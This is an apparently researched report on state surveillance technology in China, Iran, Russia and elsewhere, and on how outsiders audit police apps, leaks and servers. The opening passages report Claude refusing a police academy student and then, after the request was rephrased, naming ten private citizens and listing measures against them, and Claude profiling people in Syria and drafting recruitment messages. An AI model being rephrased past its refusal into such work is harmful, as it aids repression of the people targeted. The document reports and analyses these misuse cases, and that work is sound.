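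The case closest to the Xinjiang police systems involved a student at a Chinese police academy who wanted a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first. After the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and listed measures against them, such as stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for questioning and watching their movements. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether Claude picked these people out of the material or the student had already chosen them, or whether the police acted on the guidance.

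Simple rules no longer adequately describe how text is monitored. The cyber police unit's software collected posts through a browser, searched a government database and wrote up incidents for the unit's superiors, and a list of if-then conditions could not have done the writing. An officer who had used the IJOP app would still recognise much of the surrounding system, including its watch lists of "key persons", fixed templates and daily reports to superiors. None of the Chinese cases in the table shows a model forecasting a crime. The Uyghur travel warning comes closest, but the proposal describes a comparison of bookings with police records.

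### Fewer analysts, or the same people doing more

According to Anthropic's summary, a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This is the strongest claim about labour in any of these reports, but the detailed account of the case supports it only in part. That account describes one operator who ran four streams of work and produced dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians. It doesn't mention the earlier teams or the monthly total.

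In another operation, someone who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units there. Other software had copied conversations from over 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude turned them into profiles in Chinese that noted money problems and relatives still in Xinjiang. It then drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived, which would otherwise have required at least a translator. Claude refused some requests, including ones for covert interrogation. Anthropic reports attempts to recruit people but does not report any result.

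In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He has also seen people move to freely available models after Anthropic blocked them. The surveillance cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones, so the work doesn't seem to need the best AI available.

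Some of this work still takes many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to harass and discredit critics. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these campaigns in one province, and teams there had tried the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm the claims about the models, but it found online activity that matched several of the operations. By the user's count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments.

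### What language models still get wrong

Human reviewers still make the final decisions about ambiguous posts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. One reason is that Chinese internet users constantly invent coded slang, which often takes deep familiarity with the culture to understand. The same problem arises when foreigners are hired to write politically sensitive training material.

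Censorship also makes it harder to train models to recognise criticism of the government, because it leaves them few examples to learn from. Developers can add extra data, but the Carnegie Endowment cites simulations in which this did not make up for politically biased training material.

Errors can also come from the instructions. The contractor in Anthropic's report told Claude to put scare quotes around "human rights violations", and the state security bureau's briefings described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The model may have understood the articles perfectly well. The false positives come from the category, as they did when police put recordings of the Quran on a list of terrorist files. A better model will apply a bad category more consistently. The commercial vendor also asked for a confidence rating with each guess about a person's politics. Unless somebody checks these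 ratings against people's real opinions, a rating of 90 per cent doesn't mean that nine out of ten guesses are right.

Minority languages probably make most of these problems worse. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) includes language-model monitoring of public opinion in minority languages among its examples of surveillance aimed at ethnic minorities, so writing in these languages is no reliable protection from monitoring. But models learn from text, and far less of it exists in Uyghur or Tibetan than in Chinese. Word lists are also harder to use in Uyghur, because adding an ending can change the spelling of the word's stem. *Bala* means "child" and *balilar* means "children", so a search for the first will miss the second. A language model can learn these changes from enough examples, but it needs people who can correct its mistakes. If employers accept only Han applicants for this work, as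 Hikvision did when advertising for image labellers, few of the people checking the model's output will be able to read Uyghur.

The police could have software translate everything into Chinese first, but then any translation mistake becomes part of the evidence. An officer who reads only the Chinese version would not notice that a threatening sentence was a line from a song, as a Uyghur speaker might.

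## Apps and surveillance platforms outside China

Police in Xinjiang had many staff and few legal limits, so their apps might be simpler than those used elsewhere. A government with fewer officers has more reason to automate surveillance. Since 2020, researchers have examined official apps and surveillance platforms in several other countries. Some rely on human reports as heavily as the IJOP did, but others collect data automatically.

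### Reports from volunteers: Iran's Nazer app

Iran requires women to cover their hair, and its officials have promised to enforce this with artificial intelligence. Holistic Resilience's *Street Surveillance and Identity Discovery in the Islamic Republic* (2025) collects such promises. The chairman of a parliamentary legal committee, for example, wanted face recognition to replace physical confrontation, and wanted offenders to lose civil rights once the system had identified them. A law obliging the police to use AI for this had reached its final text when the Supreme National Security Council suspended it in December 2024.

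Iran's police already had an app called Nazer, which means "overseer". In *Nazer App*, Mohajerin and Rashidi (2024) took it apart for Filterwatch, a group that follows the country's internet controls. They found copies on the police website and in a channel on an Iranian messaging app, though it works only for people and devices that the police have approved. A user who sees a woman in a car without a proper headscarf enters the number plate, the car's model, the place and the time. The app has no face recognition, and its only camera function photographs the number plate. The user alone judges the woman's clothing, and the app's built-in manual does not define a proper hijab.

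Holistic Resilience wrote nearly two years later that Nazer users can send photos and videos of people to the police. A newer version may allow this, but the only source Holistic Resilience cites in its passage on the app is Mohajerin and Rashidi's analysis, which found that users could not.

The code also lists other offences that users cannot yet report, including rioting, drinking alcohol and eating in public during Ramadan, so a broader tool was evidently planned. In the app's help section, the answer to a question about reporting people who walk dogs is that the app accepts only hijab violations. The app does not run over a VPN, and it checks that it can reach Google before it works. It would therefore apparently stop working if the government cut the country off from the global internet during a protest.

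UN investigators also obtained a copy. According to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), when a vehicle is reported, the system flags it, alerts the police and immediately texts the registered owner, threatening to impound the car if the owner ignores the message. An update in September 2024 extended reporting to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

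This has the same weakness as the IJOP's petrol station rule, because a number plate identifies a car's owner, not the person inside it. *With hijab warnings via text, Iran expands digital surveillance on women* (Alliance of Iranian Women, 2025) reports that many men received warnings for days when no woman had been in their car. Police also send warnings based on traffic cameras, so some of these errors may not come from Nazer. After three warnings, the owner can lose the car for up to four weeks.

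Simple technology can still have serious consequences. The UN mission's longer *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes police stopping a flagged car near Tehran, taking it away and leaving a woman and her family on the highway. In June 2024, police announced they had released 8,000 impounded cars. A month later, an officer shot at a car and paralysed a passenger, Arezou Badri. Police had already registered that car for hijab violations, but said the shooting was unrelated and that the driver had refused to stop. The mission sent Iran's government 36 requests for information and received five answers, none of which included the underlying records.

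### Iran's cameras, phones and identity cards

Holistic Resilience concluded in December 2025 that Iran had no nationwide face recognition system, only scattered trials. Three months later, leaked contracts showed that the authorities had better software than most outsiders knew. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), published for the journalism group Forbidden Stories, reports that an Iranian company acquired the rights to FindFace, a Russian face recognition program, in 2019. A 2021 contract covered 200 cameras. The buyers had links to the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence, and an internal document confirms that the Guards and the ministry both used the software.

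In its advertising brochure, the maker claims that the program can find a face among 500 million in under a second with "98% probability", but doesn't give the rate at which it picks the wrong person. A promotional video shows the software marking faces at the turnstiles of a Tehran metro station. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian security researcher, assumes that the authorities used it against the protests of January 2026, but nobody has been able to confirm this. The companies and agencies involved did not reply to the journalists. The two assessments are compatible, since 200 cameras are far from a national network, but Holistic Resilience's scepticism could easily have led a protester to underestimate the risk in the metro.

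Police in Isfahan rely on people and databases to identify women who don't wear headscarves. Filterwatch's *A Battlefield Named Isfahan* (2025) draws on interviews with nearly twenty people, including some who worked for the institutions involved. Operators watch street cameras, and when they see a woman without a headscarf they text her location to agents nearby. Some agents carry devices that can read an identity card's number from less than a metre away. Others have IMSI-catchers, which imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect and reveal their SIM cards' numbers. Police can then get the matching names and phone numbers from government databases and phone companies.

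One woman received a warning less than 15 minutes after walking through the main square with her scarf around her neck. A man who had lent his identity card to his sister got a message telling him to correct her clothing, presumably because a reader had picked up his card in her bag. A portable IMSI-catcher with a range of 100 metres collects the number of every phone in the area, so in a crowded square an agent would need another way to tell which phone belonged to the woman. The head of the city's office for the "promotion of virtue" confirmed that the office had sent 97,500 warnings but denied using the street cameras.

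### Location checks: Moscow's quarantine app

In spring 2020, Moscow made people with Covid-19 or similar symptoms install an app called Social Monitoring, which tracked their location and asked them for selfies to prove they were at home. The app had roughly 70,000 users, and the city issued them nearly 54,000 fines in just over a month, according to The Hill's *Russian coronavirus app fines infected patients who have left their homes*. *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain* reports that Eduard Lysenko, the official in charge, put the total at 216 million rubles. That is about 4,000 rubles, or 57 dollars, per fine.

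Mistaken fines revealed this app's errors without anyone having to decompile it. The city fined a bedridden professor who had not left her home in over a year. An official who visited her would have seen that she could not have gone out, so the fine probably rested on the app's data alone. Another user said the app crashed while she was taking a photo, and she later discovered fines of 620 dollars. Euronews' *Russia's tracking app sparks fury after mistakenly fining users* (2020) describes a woman who accepted a fine for not installing the app but then received two more because it had found her outside her flat. She asked how an app she had never installed could track her.

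The app seems to have treated missing data as proof of a violation, as the IJOP did with phones that went "off-grid". But a patient who didn't send a selfie might have been asleep, since the app sometimes requested one at night. City Hall cancelled 468 fines for missed night-time requests, according to Republic World's *Patients critical of Russia virus tracking app* (2020). That is under 1 per cent of the total.

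The true error rate is unknown. The authorities received more than 2,500 complaints, roughly one for every 20 fines, but some people who complained may have gone out, and others may have paid wrongful fines without complaining. In *Intrusive Tracking App Wrongly Fines Muscovites* (2020), Human Rights Watch called on the city to drop the app and warned that it could discourage people from getting tested.

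### Required and official apps: MAX and the White House app

Since September 2025, every new smart device sold in Russia has had to come with MAX, a messenger from the Russian company VK. The University of Helsinki's *A digital iron curtain* notes that its marketing presents it as a convenient "super-app" for chats, payments and government services. The state has also blocked MAX's main rivals, WhatsApp and Telegram. By April 2026, 68 million people used MAX on an average day.

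The first technical evidence about MAX came from its network traffic. *Russian messenger MAX found using multiple IP detection services* reports that members of a forum on internet censorship recorded the official app's traffic and saw it contact competitors' servers and foreign services that report a phone's IP address. Such requests can reveal a VPN. If the phone has a Moscow IP address when it contacts a Russian server but a Dutch one when it contacts a foreign server, it is probably sending its foreign traffic through a VPN.

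RKS Global, a digital rights group, analysed MAX, Russia's state-backed messaging app, and told TechRadar it could "fully confirm" that the app detects VPNs (*Russia's state-backed MAX app may know if you are using a VPN*). MAX replied that it used the data to ensure good service. Frenkel (2026), in *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia’s Messaging App Max*, thinks the most likely purpose is to restrict sensitive functions, such as digital signatures, when a VPN is on. He adds that the developers cut back the checks after the press reported them, and that the app stopped sending out the results.

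In May 2026, a user of the technology site Habr published a much longer list of findings from the decompiled Android app. Meduza's *You already know Russia’s Max messenger spies on users* (2026) describes the most serious ones:

- The app could recognise speech during calls, identify speakers by voice, pick out keywords and write transcripts. It stored the recordings without encryption.
- A command from the server can switch off the check that the app is talking to the real MAX server. Anyone who controls the network in between, such as a phone company, could then read the traffic.
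- The developers can lock users out until they install a new version straight from MAX's own website, bypassing Google's app store.

RKS Global confirmed several of the claims by static analysis, according to TechNadu's *Russian Researcher Alleges MAX App Includes Surveillance Features, VPN Detection Capabilities*. MAX called the post "fake". After another user reported the speech recogniser in April, the company said its calls used machine learning to judge connection quality. That would not explain a function that transcribes conversations. Automatic captions would explain it, but the company did not mention them. The developers removed the recogniser on 14 May, four days before the post appeared, though a future update could restore it. Nobody has shown that the recogniser ever transcribed a real user's call.

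The recogniser may matter less than it seems, because MAX lacks default end-to-end encryption, which would let only the people in a conversation read it. Frenkel writes that the authorities can already obtain every message and call from the service, and that neural networks filter them for the security agencies. The access follows from how the messenger works, but he gives no source for the neural networks. He thinks people fear the wrong things. For example, MAX is extremely unlikely to be able to read what is inside other apps, because phone operating systems prevent this, and the state already has better location data from phone masts.

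Many Russians find ways to avoid MAX. Some install a fake copy that displays only an error screen, to convince their employers that the app won't start. DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) reports that some officials buy a separate phone for MAX. A second phone keeps their other apps and contacts away from MAX but doesn't protect what they write in it.

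The official White House app raised some of the same questions. The US government launched it in March 2026, promising "unparalleled access to the Trump Administration". It is for the public, unlike Mobile Fortify, the face search app for immigration officers. *I Decompiled the White House's New App* (Thereallo, 2026) describes copying the Android version from a phone in minutes and running it through a free decompiler. Most of the program was in a compiled bundle, so Thereallo extracted all the bundle's text and searched it for web addresses.

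The app mostly delivers news, live streams and photo galleries, and it has a link for reporting people to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. When a user opens another website inside the app, it inserts code that hides cookie notices, login walls and paywalls. Thereallo reproduces this code, so the finding is solid. The post's subtitle also says the app "tracks your GPS every 4.5 minutes", but the evidence for that is mixed. The app's settings list a component named "withNoLocation", and a headline that Thereallo links to describes the app as only "one command away" from such tracking. Android doesn't let an app read a phone's precise location unless the user agrees.

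### Location data without a state app: Webloc

A government can avoid these obstacles by buying data that other companies' apps have collected. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) examines a system from the company Penlink that uses advertising data to monitor hundreds of millions of people around the world.

The data comes from ordinary apps. For example, a free weather app with space for an advert might send a request to an exchange where advertisers bid for the space. The request can include the phone's location and its advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone across apps. Many bidders see the request, including those that lose the auction, and some may keep the data and sell it. Other apps contain a component that sends locations directly to a data company.

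A buyer can then sort the records by identifier and time, just as police platforms sort records by identity number. The sorted records might show that one phone is in a block of flats at night and at a school on weekdays. If 300 people live in the block, and one in 1,000 of the city's residents works at the school, the expected number of the block's residents who work there by chance is only 0.3. The phone's owner is probably the only person who fits, and police can get the name from an address register.

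The records have gaps. A phone appears only when one of its apps sends a location, some locations are estimated from an IP address, and the owner can reset or switch off the identifier. A claim to monitor hundreds of millions of people therefore probably refers to the number of people in the data, and the record of any one person may be patchy. Even so, the system works without predictions, police visits or the cooperation of the people it follows. Reverse engineering also does little to reveal it, because an analyst who takes the weather app apart will find ordinary advertising code and no trace of the police.

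### Network filtering for export: Geedge Networks

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the national internet filter known as the Great Firewall, sells equipment for internet providers' data centres. According to The Globe and Mail, the company claims on its website that more than 40 "global service providers" use its products, but it names no country. Over 100,000 of its internal documents, including source code, leaked in September 2025. They show work for Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one unnamed country, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. Neither the company nor the Chinese authorities answered The Globe and Mail's questions.

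The main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects all the traffic that passes through it. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, but a phone usually sends the website's name before encryption begins, so a simple rule can block a site by name. VPNs hide the name, so the gateway also uses machine-learning models to recognise types of traffic. Such models typically rely on the size and timing of packets.

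The evidence on the Geedge Networks firewall is much better than for the IJOP because researchers have its source code, which is normally unavailable. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. The code can show what the product is able to do, but not which functions each customer switched on.

Some of the more alarming functions are less certain. heise online's *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries* reports that the software can block VPNs, spy on individual users and insert malware into their traffic, and that Geedge was still working on large-scale cyberattacks. Inserting malware into a download generally requires a connection that the phone does not properly check. Most apps check their connections, so the switch in MAX that turns the check off is worrying.

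Filtering has not replaced internet shutdowns in Myanmar. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that the internet provider Frontiir had Geedge's hardware in its data centres there, though Frontiir denied assisting with censorship or surveillance. The military government ordered 74 shutdowns in 2024.

### Targeted spyware: UltraMob

Spyware takes over one person's phone, and the best-known products use sophisticated techniques to do it. Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, has used zero-days, flaws the phone's maker does not yet know about. UltraMob, which the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno discovered, instead relies on persuading people to install it.

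Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026) describes websites that copied the support pages of six Italian phone operators and added a button for downloading a "Smart Scan". Another site imitated a hospital's medical records page, and one offered Halloween gambling games with gift cards as prizes. On Android, the download was the spyware. Osservatorio Nessuno links part of the operation to Robco, a little-known Italian company.

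The iPhone version was an app called MySupport, which was advertised as a phone signal tester and was on Apple's App Store from April to September 2026. It did no spying until the target ran a small script and entered a "Pro" code. The script sent the text "5G" to a function supposedly for finding the nearest phone mast, and the function returned the address of the spyware's server only after receiving that text. Anyone who only downloaded the app, perhaps including Apple's reviewers, would have seen a harmless tool.

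The app got onto phones through ordinary fraud, but its developers hid it skilfully. Once active, it could record through the microphone, follow the phone's location and copy contacts and photos. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting on the Apple App Store for Months*, reports that it played a silent sound file so that the iPhone would not suspend it, and stopped recording when the owner unlocked the phone so that they would not notice the microphone indicator.

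Specialists from Amnesty International and Citizen Lab examined both versions and confirmed the findings. Apple removed the app after the researchers reported it. An outside estimate puts its downloads at fewer than 5,000, and the researchers found no victims. The evidence of what UltraMob can do is excellent, but it does not show whom anyone used it against.

### Claims and findings compared

| Case | Claimed capability | Shown capability | Strength of evidence |
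|---|---|---|---|
| Nazer | AI enforcement of dress rules | Approved users report number plates, and owners get texts | Strong: two teams obtained the app |
| FindFace in Iran | Finds a face among 500 million in under a second | Marks faces in a metro station video | Strong for the purchase, weak for accuracy |
| Moscow's quarantine app | Detects patients who leave home | Checks location and selfies, but also led to fines for people who stayed in | Strong that errors occurred, weak on how many |
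| MAX | Protects user data, according to its makers; reads other apps, according to rumour | Detects VPNs; contained a speech recogniser | Strong for VPN detection, fair for the recogniser, none for its use |
| White House app | Tracks location every 4.5 minutes, according to a critic | Hides cookie notices and paywalls | Strong for the hiding code, weak for active tracking |
| Webloc | Monitors hundreds of millions of people | Follows phones through advertising data | Good for the method, unclear for any one person |
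| Geedge's gateway | Filters a whole country's traffic | Inspects traffic and blocks it by rule | Strong for the software, weaker for each customer's use |
| UltraMob | Tests phone signal | Records sound and location, copies photos | Very strong for the spyware, none for victims |

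## Auditing the servers that an app only talks to

Researchers could take apart the apps that came with Nazer, MAX and UltraMob. But a police server stays in a police data centre, so outsiders have to learn about it from copied data, paperwork, configuration mistakes, experiments and people who worked with it.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
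| Leaked database | Which records police kept and how they linked them | That the records are true | Someone forged it, or copied only part |
| Procurement record | What an agency ordered, from whom and at what price | That the product works | Agencies leave sensitive contracts unpublished |
| Exposed server | What officers see on their screens | That officers rely on it | It holds test data, or vanishes overnight |
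| Outside test | How a system reacts to a chosen input | What it records silently | The operator changes the rules halfway through |
| Vendor's kit or manual | Which functions a product offers | Which functions a customer uses | It describes an old version |
| AI company's misuse records | What a user asked a model to do | What the user's other software did | Nobody else can check the logs |
| Interview | How staff treated the computer's output | How the computer produced it | The witness repeats what superiors claimed |

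### Showing that a leak is genuine

To authenticate the leaked Urumqi police database, Human Rights Watch compared its master list of file hashes with the list inside Fengcai, the border app. All but 29 of the roughly 50,000 entries on the master list are also in the app. An MD5 hash can take 2^128 values, so hashes invented by a forger would not have matched.

A forger could instead have copied real hashes. The Open Technology Fund published its analysis of Jingwang Weishi, the app for Urumqi residents, in February 2018, and anyone could have taken hashes from that app, but it held only about 47,000. The longer Fengcai list did not become public until July 2019. The leaked list also gives each file's name, which the hash does not reveal. Well-resourced researchers and reporters later recovered under 3 per cent of the files on the Fengcai list, so a forger would have had to guess most of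 the names. One recovered file whose contents clearly contradicted its name would have raised suspicion.

There is weaker evidence that the table of phone searches is authentic, because a forger could have copied its format from the Open Technology Fund's published analysis. Its hashes match the master list, and it is hard to see why someone with a genuine list would invent 11 million searches. Still, the database has over 1,600 tables, and checking one does not rule out false rows in another.

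A genuine record may also be incomplete or wrong. The Intercept describes a police report on the Urumqi woman whose religious discussion group led officers to watch her brother's household. It records 168 religious audio files that police found with her, her husband and another couple. The other couple went to a camp. Police transferred the woman and her husband to a different bureau, and the record does not show what happened to them afterward.

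Human Rights Watch rounded some figures up because exact ones could have exposed the source of the leak. If the police were adding about 60 files a day to the list, an exact row count would date the copy to a single day, and the police might then identify who made it from access logs. A count rounded to the nearest thousand would only narrow the date to a span of about 17 days. Rounding makes little difference to accuracy here. If the reported 1,400 flagged phones were rounded up from as few as 1,301, and the 1.2 million searched phones from as few as 1.1 million, the share of phones with a listed file is between 0.11 and 0.13 per cent.

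Sometimes the originals have to stay secret too. A reviewer of the Xinjiang Papers, an earlier leak of party documents, explains in RUSI's *Peering into China's Decision-Making* that publishing the originals would endanger the source. The reviewer saw them and would have refused to assess the analysis otherwise, but other readers have to trust the few people who have had access.

Zenz checked the speeches in the Xinjiang Police Files, the hacked police records, against the Xinjiang Papers, according to VOA. This is weaker evidence than a match with a police app, because it compares one leak with another. Zenz told DW that faking so many images would be much harder than faking documents. That was a good argument in 2022, but image generators have since weakened it for any new leak. Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the 'Xinjiang Police Files'* doubts that peer review established that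 the files were authentic. The journal replied that both reviewers had access to the metadata, the hidden details stored with each file. The criticism is fair, because academic reviewers judge a paper's argument and can't inspect the police computers. Evidence that others can check themselves is better support for the files than peer review.

People in the data face more danger than the researchers. The World (2022) describes a Uyghur woman abroad who keeps going through a leaked database in case she has missed a name. She hasn't been able to speak to her family since 2016, and Uyghurs in China may face arrest for receiving a call from relatives abroad. So investigators can't call the people on a list to ask whether it is correct. If the names are published, families learn what happened, but the police also learn which records have leaked.

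### Following the orders

Chinese government bodies publish notices of what they buy. For the C4ADS study, Kondi used such records because they document the state's own purchasing decisions. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put the number of records at 346,298. (Their regional figures add up to 900 more, which makes no practical difference.)

To find surveillance contracts among the records, C4ADS drew up 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged only records that contained at least two, because one term alone could turn up in an ordinary purchase. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) quotes this method. The filter can still flag irrelevant records and miss relevant ones. It might flag a university's order for a "big data" teaching laboratory with "facial recognition" on the door, but it would not flag a police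 order for "platform maintenance, phase two".

In Xinjiang the filter flagged 368 contracts, about three in every thousand records. Police bureaus were the listed buyers in 55 of these (15 per cent). Kondi nevertheless finds that the police are the main buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions. Both findings can be true if the remaining Xinjiang contracts are spread among many other agencies, or if other agencies buy on behalf of the police.

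The Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, nearly four years after the first IJOP app came out, so they can't include the original purchase of the IJOP. Regional totals are also hard to compare because the records cover different lengths of time. Inner Mongolia has 165,940 records over about 146 months, or about 1,100 a month, while Xinjiang has 112,077 over 56 months, or about 2,000 a month. C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear online and calls its regional comparisons "indicative rather than definitive".

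Procurement records are weak evidence that a product works. Suppose a county police bureau invites bids for a platform that gives "early warning of mass incidents with 90 per cent accuracy". A company replies that its product meets the requirement and wins the contract. Officers watch a demonstration on the company's sample data, sign the acceptance form and pay. Four official documents may then contain the 90 per cent figure, although nobody has measured the product's accuracy.

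In 2025, police in Shanghai's Putuo district invited bids for a "holistic personnel profile system" worth about 200,000 dollars, according to Chinascope's summary of a DW report. The notice is good evidence that the district wanted to profile people, but it doesn't show what the system could do. The price suggests a ready-made product rather than new research, but that is a guess.

Researchers can learn more by adding other sources. ChinaFile did no first-hand reporting in China because it had become so difficult, and used purchasing notices instead. Its study asked how well the systems worked, but notices alone can't answer that. Reporters for a Washington Post investigation, republished by Stars and Stripes (2022), could not see the data that Chinese opinion-monitoring systems had collected. However, four people in Beijing who worked in government opinion analysis gave them evidence of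 use, describing software that was collecting Facebook and Twitter data in real time. The Associated Press (2025) combined leaked emails and databases with marketing material and thousands of purchasing records, many of them from ChinaFile.

Hardware orders give a rough idea of what a server could compute. In a May report, C4ADS (2026) traced American and Taiwanese technology into surveillance infrastructure in Xinjiang. A machine with ordinary processors can join tables and add up points, but it would struggle to run a large language model over a million posts a day. Powerful graphics chips make that possible, but their presence doesn't show that anyone is doing it.

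### Looking at an open server

The login page of the Zhangjiakou police platform had the password already filled in, but whether a researcher may click "log in" on such a page depends on the country. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated this as a question of whether the gates to the data are up or down. A login page looks like a closed gate, but that is doubtful when anyone can see the password. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy may not cover a journalist who wants to know what the police record.

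German courts have been stricter. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer 3,000 euros for accessing a company's database with a password he had found in plain text in its software, although he had helped expose the security hole. Researchers with relatives in China also have to consider what Chinese police might do, regardless of the law where they live.

A careful researcher would look up their own record first, as Marc Hofer did in Zhangjiakou, and ask other people before opening theirs. The researcher could also write down the fields and menus without copying the contents. But this restraint would limit what they could learn. Hofer could tell that the platform gave everyone the same risk level only because he had opened many profiles.

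Reporting an exposed server is awkward too. Security researchers normally warn the owner before they publish. Here a warning would protect the people in the database from criminals, but it would also help the police hide the system. Publishing first could expose those people to criminals. Either way the evidence tends to disappear, so researchers need dated screenshots and a second person who saw the site while it was up.

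### Testing from outside

Some servers react to what outsiders send them, as WeChat's did in Citizen Lab's tests. A reliable test changes one thing at a time and includes a harmless message as a control. If the control also fails to arrive, the connection probably caused the failure.

Testers can often find a banned term by repeatedly halving a blocked message. Suppose WeChat blocks a message of 1,024 words because of one of them. Sending each half separately shows which half contains it, and ten rounds narrow 1,024 words down to one. If both halves get through, the filter probably blocks two terms only when they appear together, and each half contained one of them. The tester can then keep one half whole while cutting down the other.

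If every test image gets past a filter, an auditor can estimate the largest share the filter is likely to catch. In one WeChat test, all 150 images with disguised text got through. If the filter caught 2 per cent of such images, the chance of this result would be 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent, so the filter probably caught less than 2 per cent. This estimate applies only to that kind of image at the time of the test, and Tencent could have changed the filter soon afterwards.

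Researchers can test AI models in much the same way. ASPI gave Chinese models fixed prompts about a set of images and used "semantic distance", a measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning. This method can show that one model describes a protest differently from another, but not which models the police use.

A phone's traffic can also be revealing when a server sends no useful reply. Tibetans had to install an app from China's National Anti-Fraud Centre, officially to protect them from scams. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024) combined a Tibetan refugee's account with dynamic analysis of the app's Android and Windows versions. It found that the data collected could serve purposes beyond fraud detection. Neither the refugee's account of being made to install the app nor the analysis of what it collected could show how the data was later used.

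Police platforms are the hardest to test because an input may lead to a police visit. To check the IJOP's petrol station rule, somebody in Xinjiang would have to fill up another person's car and see whether the police responded, which no responsible researcher could ask for. This kind of testing can't detect surveillance that gives the user no sign of it, as with the TOM-Skype messages that the program reported without blocking.

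### Manuals, misuse records and witnesses

The system a customer runs may differ from the one described in the vendor's manual. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account of leaked documents from Geedge, which sells internet filters. The account found that the company adapts its strategy to different clients and reuses equipment left behind by competitors. Two countries with the same Geedge product may therefore have quite different systems. A development kit is better evidence than a brochure, because a researcher can run its code on their own pictures and count the errors.

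OpenAI and Anthropic base their misuse reports on internal records that outsiders can't inspect. The reports show users' actual requests, which tenders don't. But more careful users may never appear in them, and both companies have an interest in how the reports make their safeguards look.

Former officers are the best source on how these systems are used in practice. Only someone who was there could have described officials asking villagers leading questions to close an IJOP task. But the same officers may know nothing about the software beyond what a superior told them, such as that computers cannot lie. Investigators learn more by asking what an officer saw on the screen, when they saw it and what they did next than by asking whether the system used AI. Two witnesses from the same office may also agree only because they heard the same rumour.

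### Old evidence and uncertain money

The Urumqi records end in 2019 and the audited IJOP app is even older, so somebody would have to pay for new audits. The Open Technology Fund paid for the audits of Jingwang Weishi, the IJOP app, Fengcai and "Study the Great Nation". It mainly supports tools for evading censorship, but according to its *Security Lab* page, its auditors can also examine state software that people suspect of malicious intent.

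The fund nearly lost its money in 2025. On 15 March, Kari Lake, who ran its parent body, the US Agency for Global Media, terminated its grant. The Open Technology Fund (2025) sued five days later, complaining that it had still not been paid for March. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake* describes the rest of the case. The agency withdrew the termination before a hearing, then withheld the payments for April, May and June. In June and again in November, Judge Royce Lamberth ordered it to pay. On 26 March 2026 he ruled that the fund was entitled to the whole sum, which was 43.5 million dollars according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). The parties told the court in July that the money had arrived.

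Other projects fared worse. heise online's *US has stopped funding technology against internet blockades* reports, citing the Guardian, that the United States had ended support for various projects under a programme that distributed 94 million dollars in 2024.

The Open Technology Fund's future is unsettled. In *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*, Hogg (2026) told a congressional committee that Congress had set aside 40.5 million dollars for the fund in the 2026 financial year, and asked for at least 60 million in 2027. The administration's plan for 2027 would let the Secretary of State distribute the money without guaranteeing any grantee its past share. A provision that senators want in the annual defence bill would make the fund independent and give it 50 million dollars a year. *Lame-Duck Lawmakers Plot $50 Million Annual Taxpayer Giveaway To An Untouchable Nonprofit* (DataRepublican,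 2026) attacks the provision because it requires no annual audit and would leave the fund outside the Freedom of Information Act. The final bill was due in early December 2026.

Even if the fund were secure, that would not mean many audits of police apps. DataRepublican reports that three makers of censorship-evasion tools took most of the fund's 44 million dollars in contract spending. Some research money is available, and Citizen Lab's *Call for Applications* lists app security among the topics for a programme the lab founded with the fund.

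Dependence on American government money also affects which apps get examined. Professional teams took apart the Chinese apps, while a single blogger examined the White House app. This doesn't make the findings on Chinese apps wrong, and anybody with the same file can check them. But there may be few reports about a country's apps only because nobody paid for the research.

### Auditing the claim "this platform predicts unrest"

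If a company claims that its police platform predicts unrest, an auditor first has to define the claim precisely enough that it could be false. "Unrest" might mean a public protest of at least 20 people, and "predicts" might mean that the platform names the district and week of the protest before it begins. A company that rejects every such definition has made no testable claim. HRIC (2026) describes profiles that estimate people's "political risk" before they have taken any public action. Such a score can't be shown to be wrong unless someone specifies what a high-risk person is expected to do, and by when.

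The claim then breaks up into smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Police use the platform | Payment records, logins over many months, officers who remember it | Only sample data, or logins only from the developers |
| Data arrives in time | The time of each event and the time its record reached the server | Most records arrive after the protests they concern |
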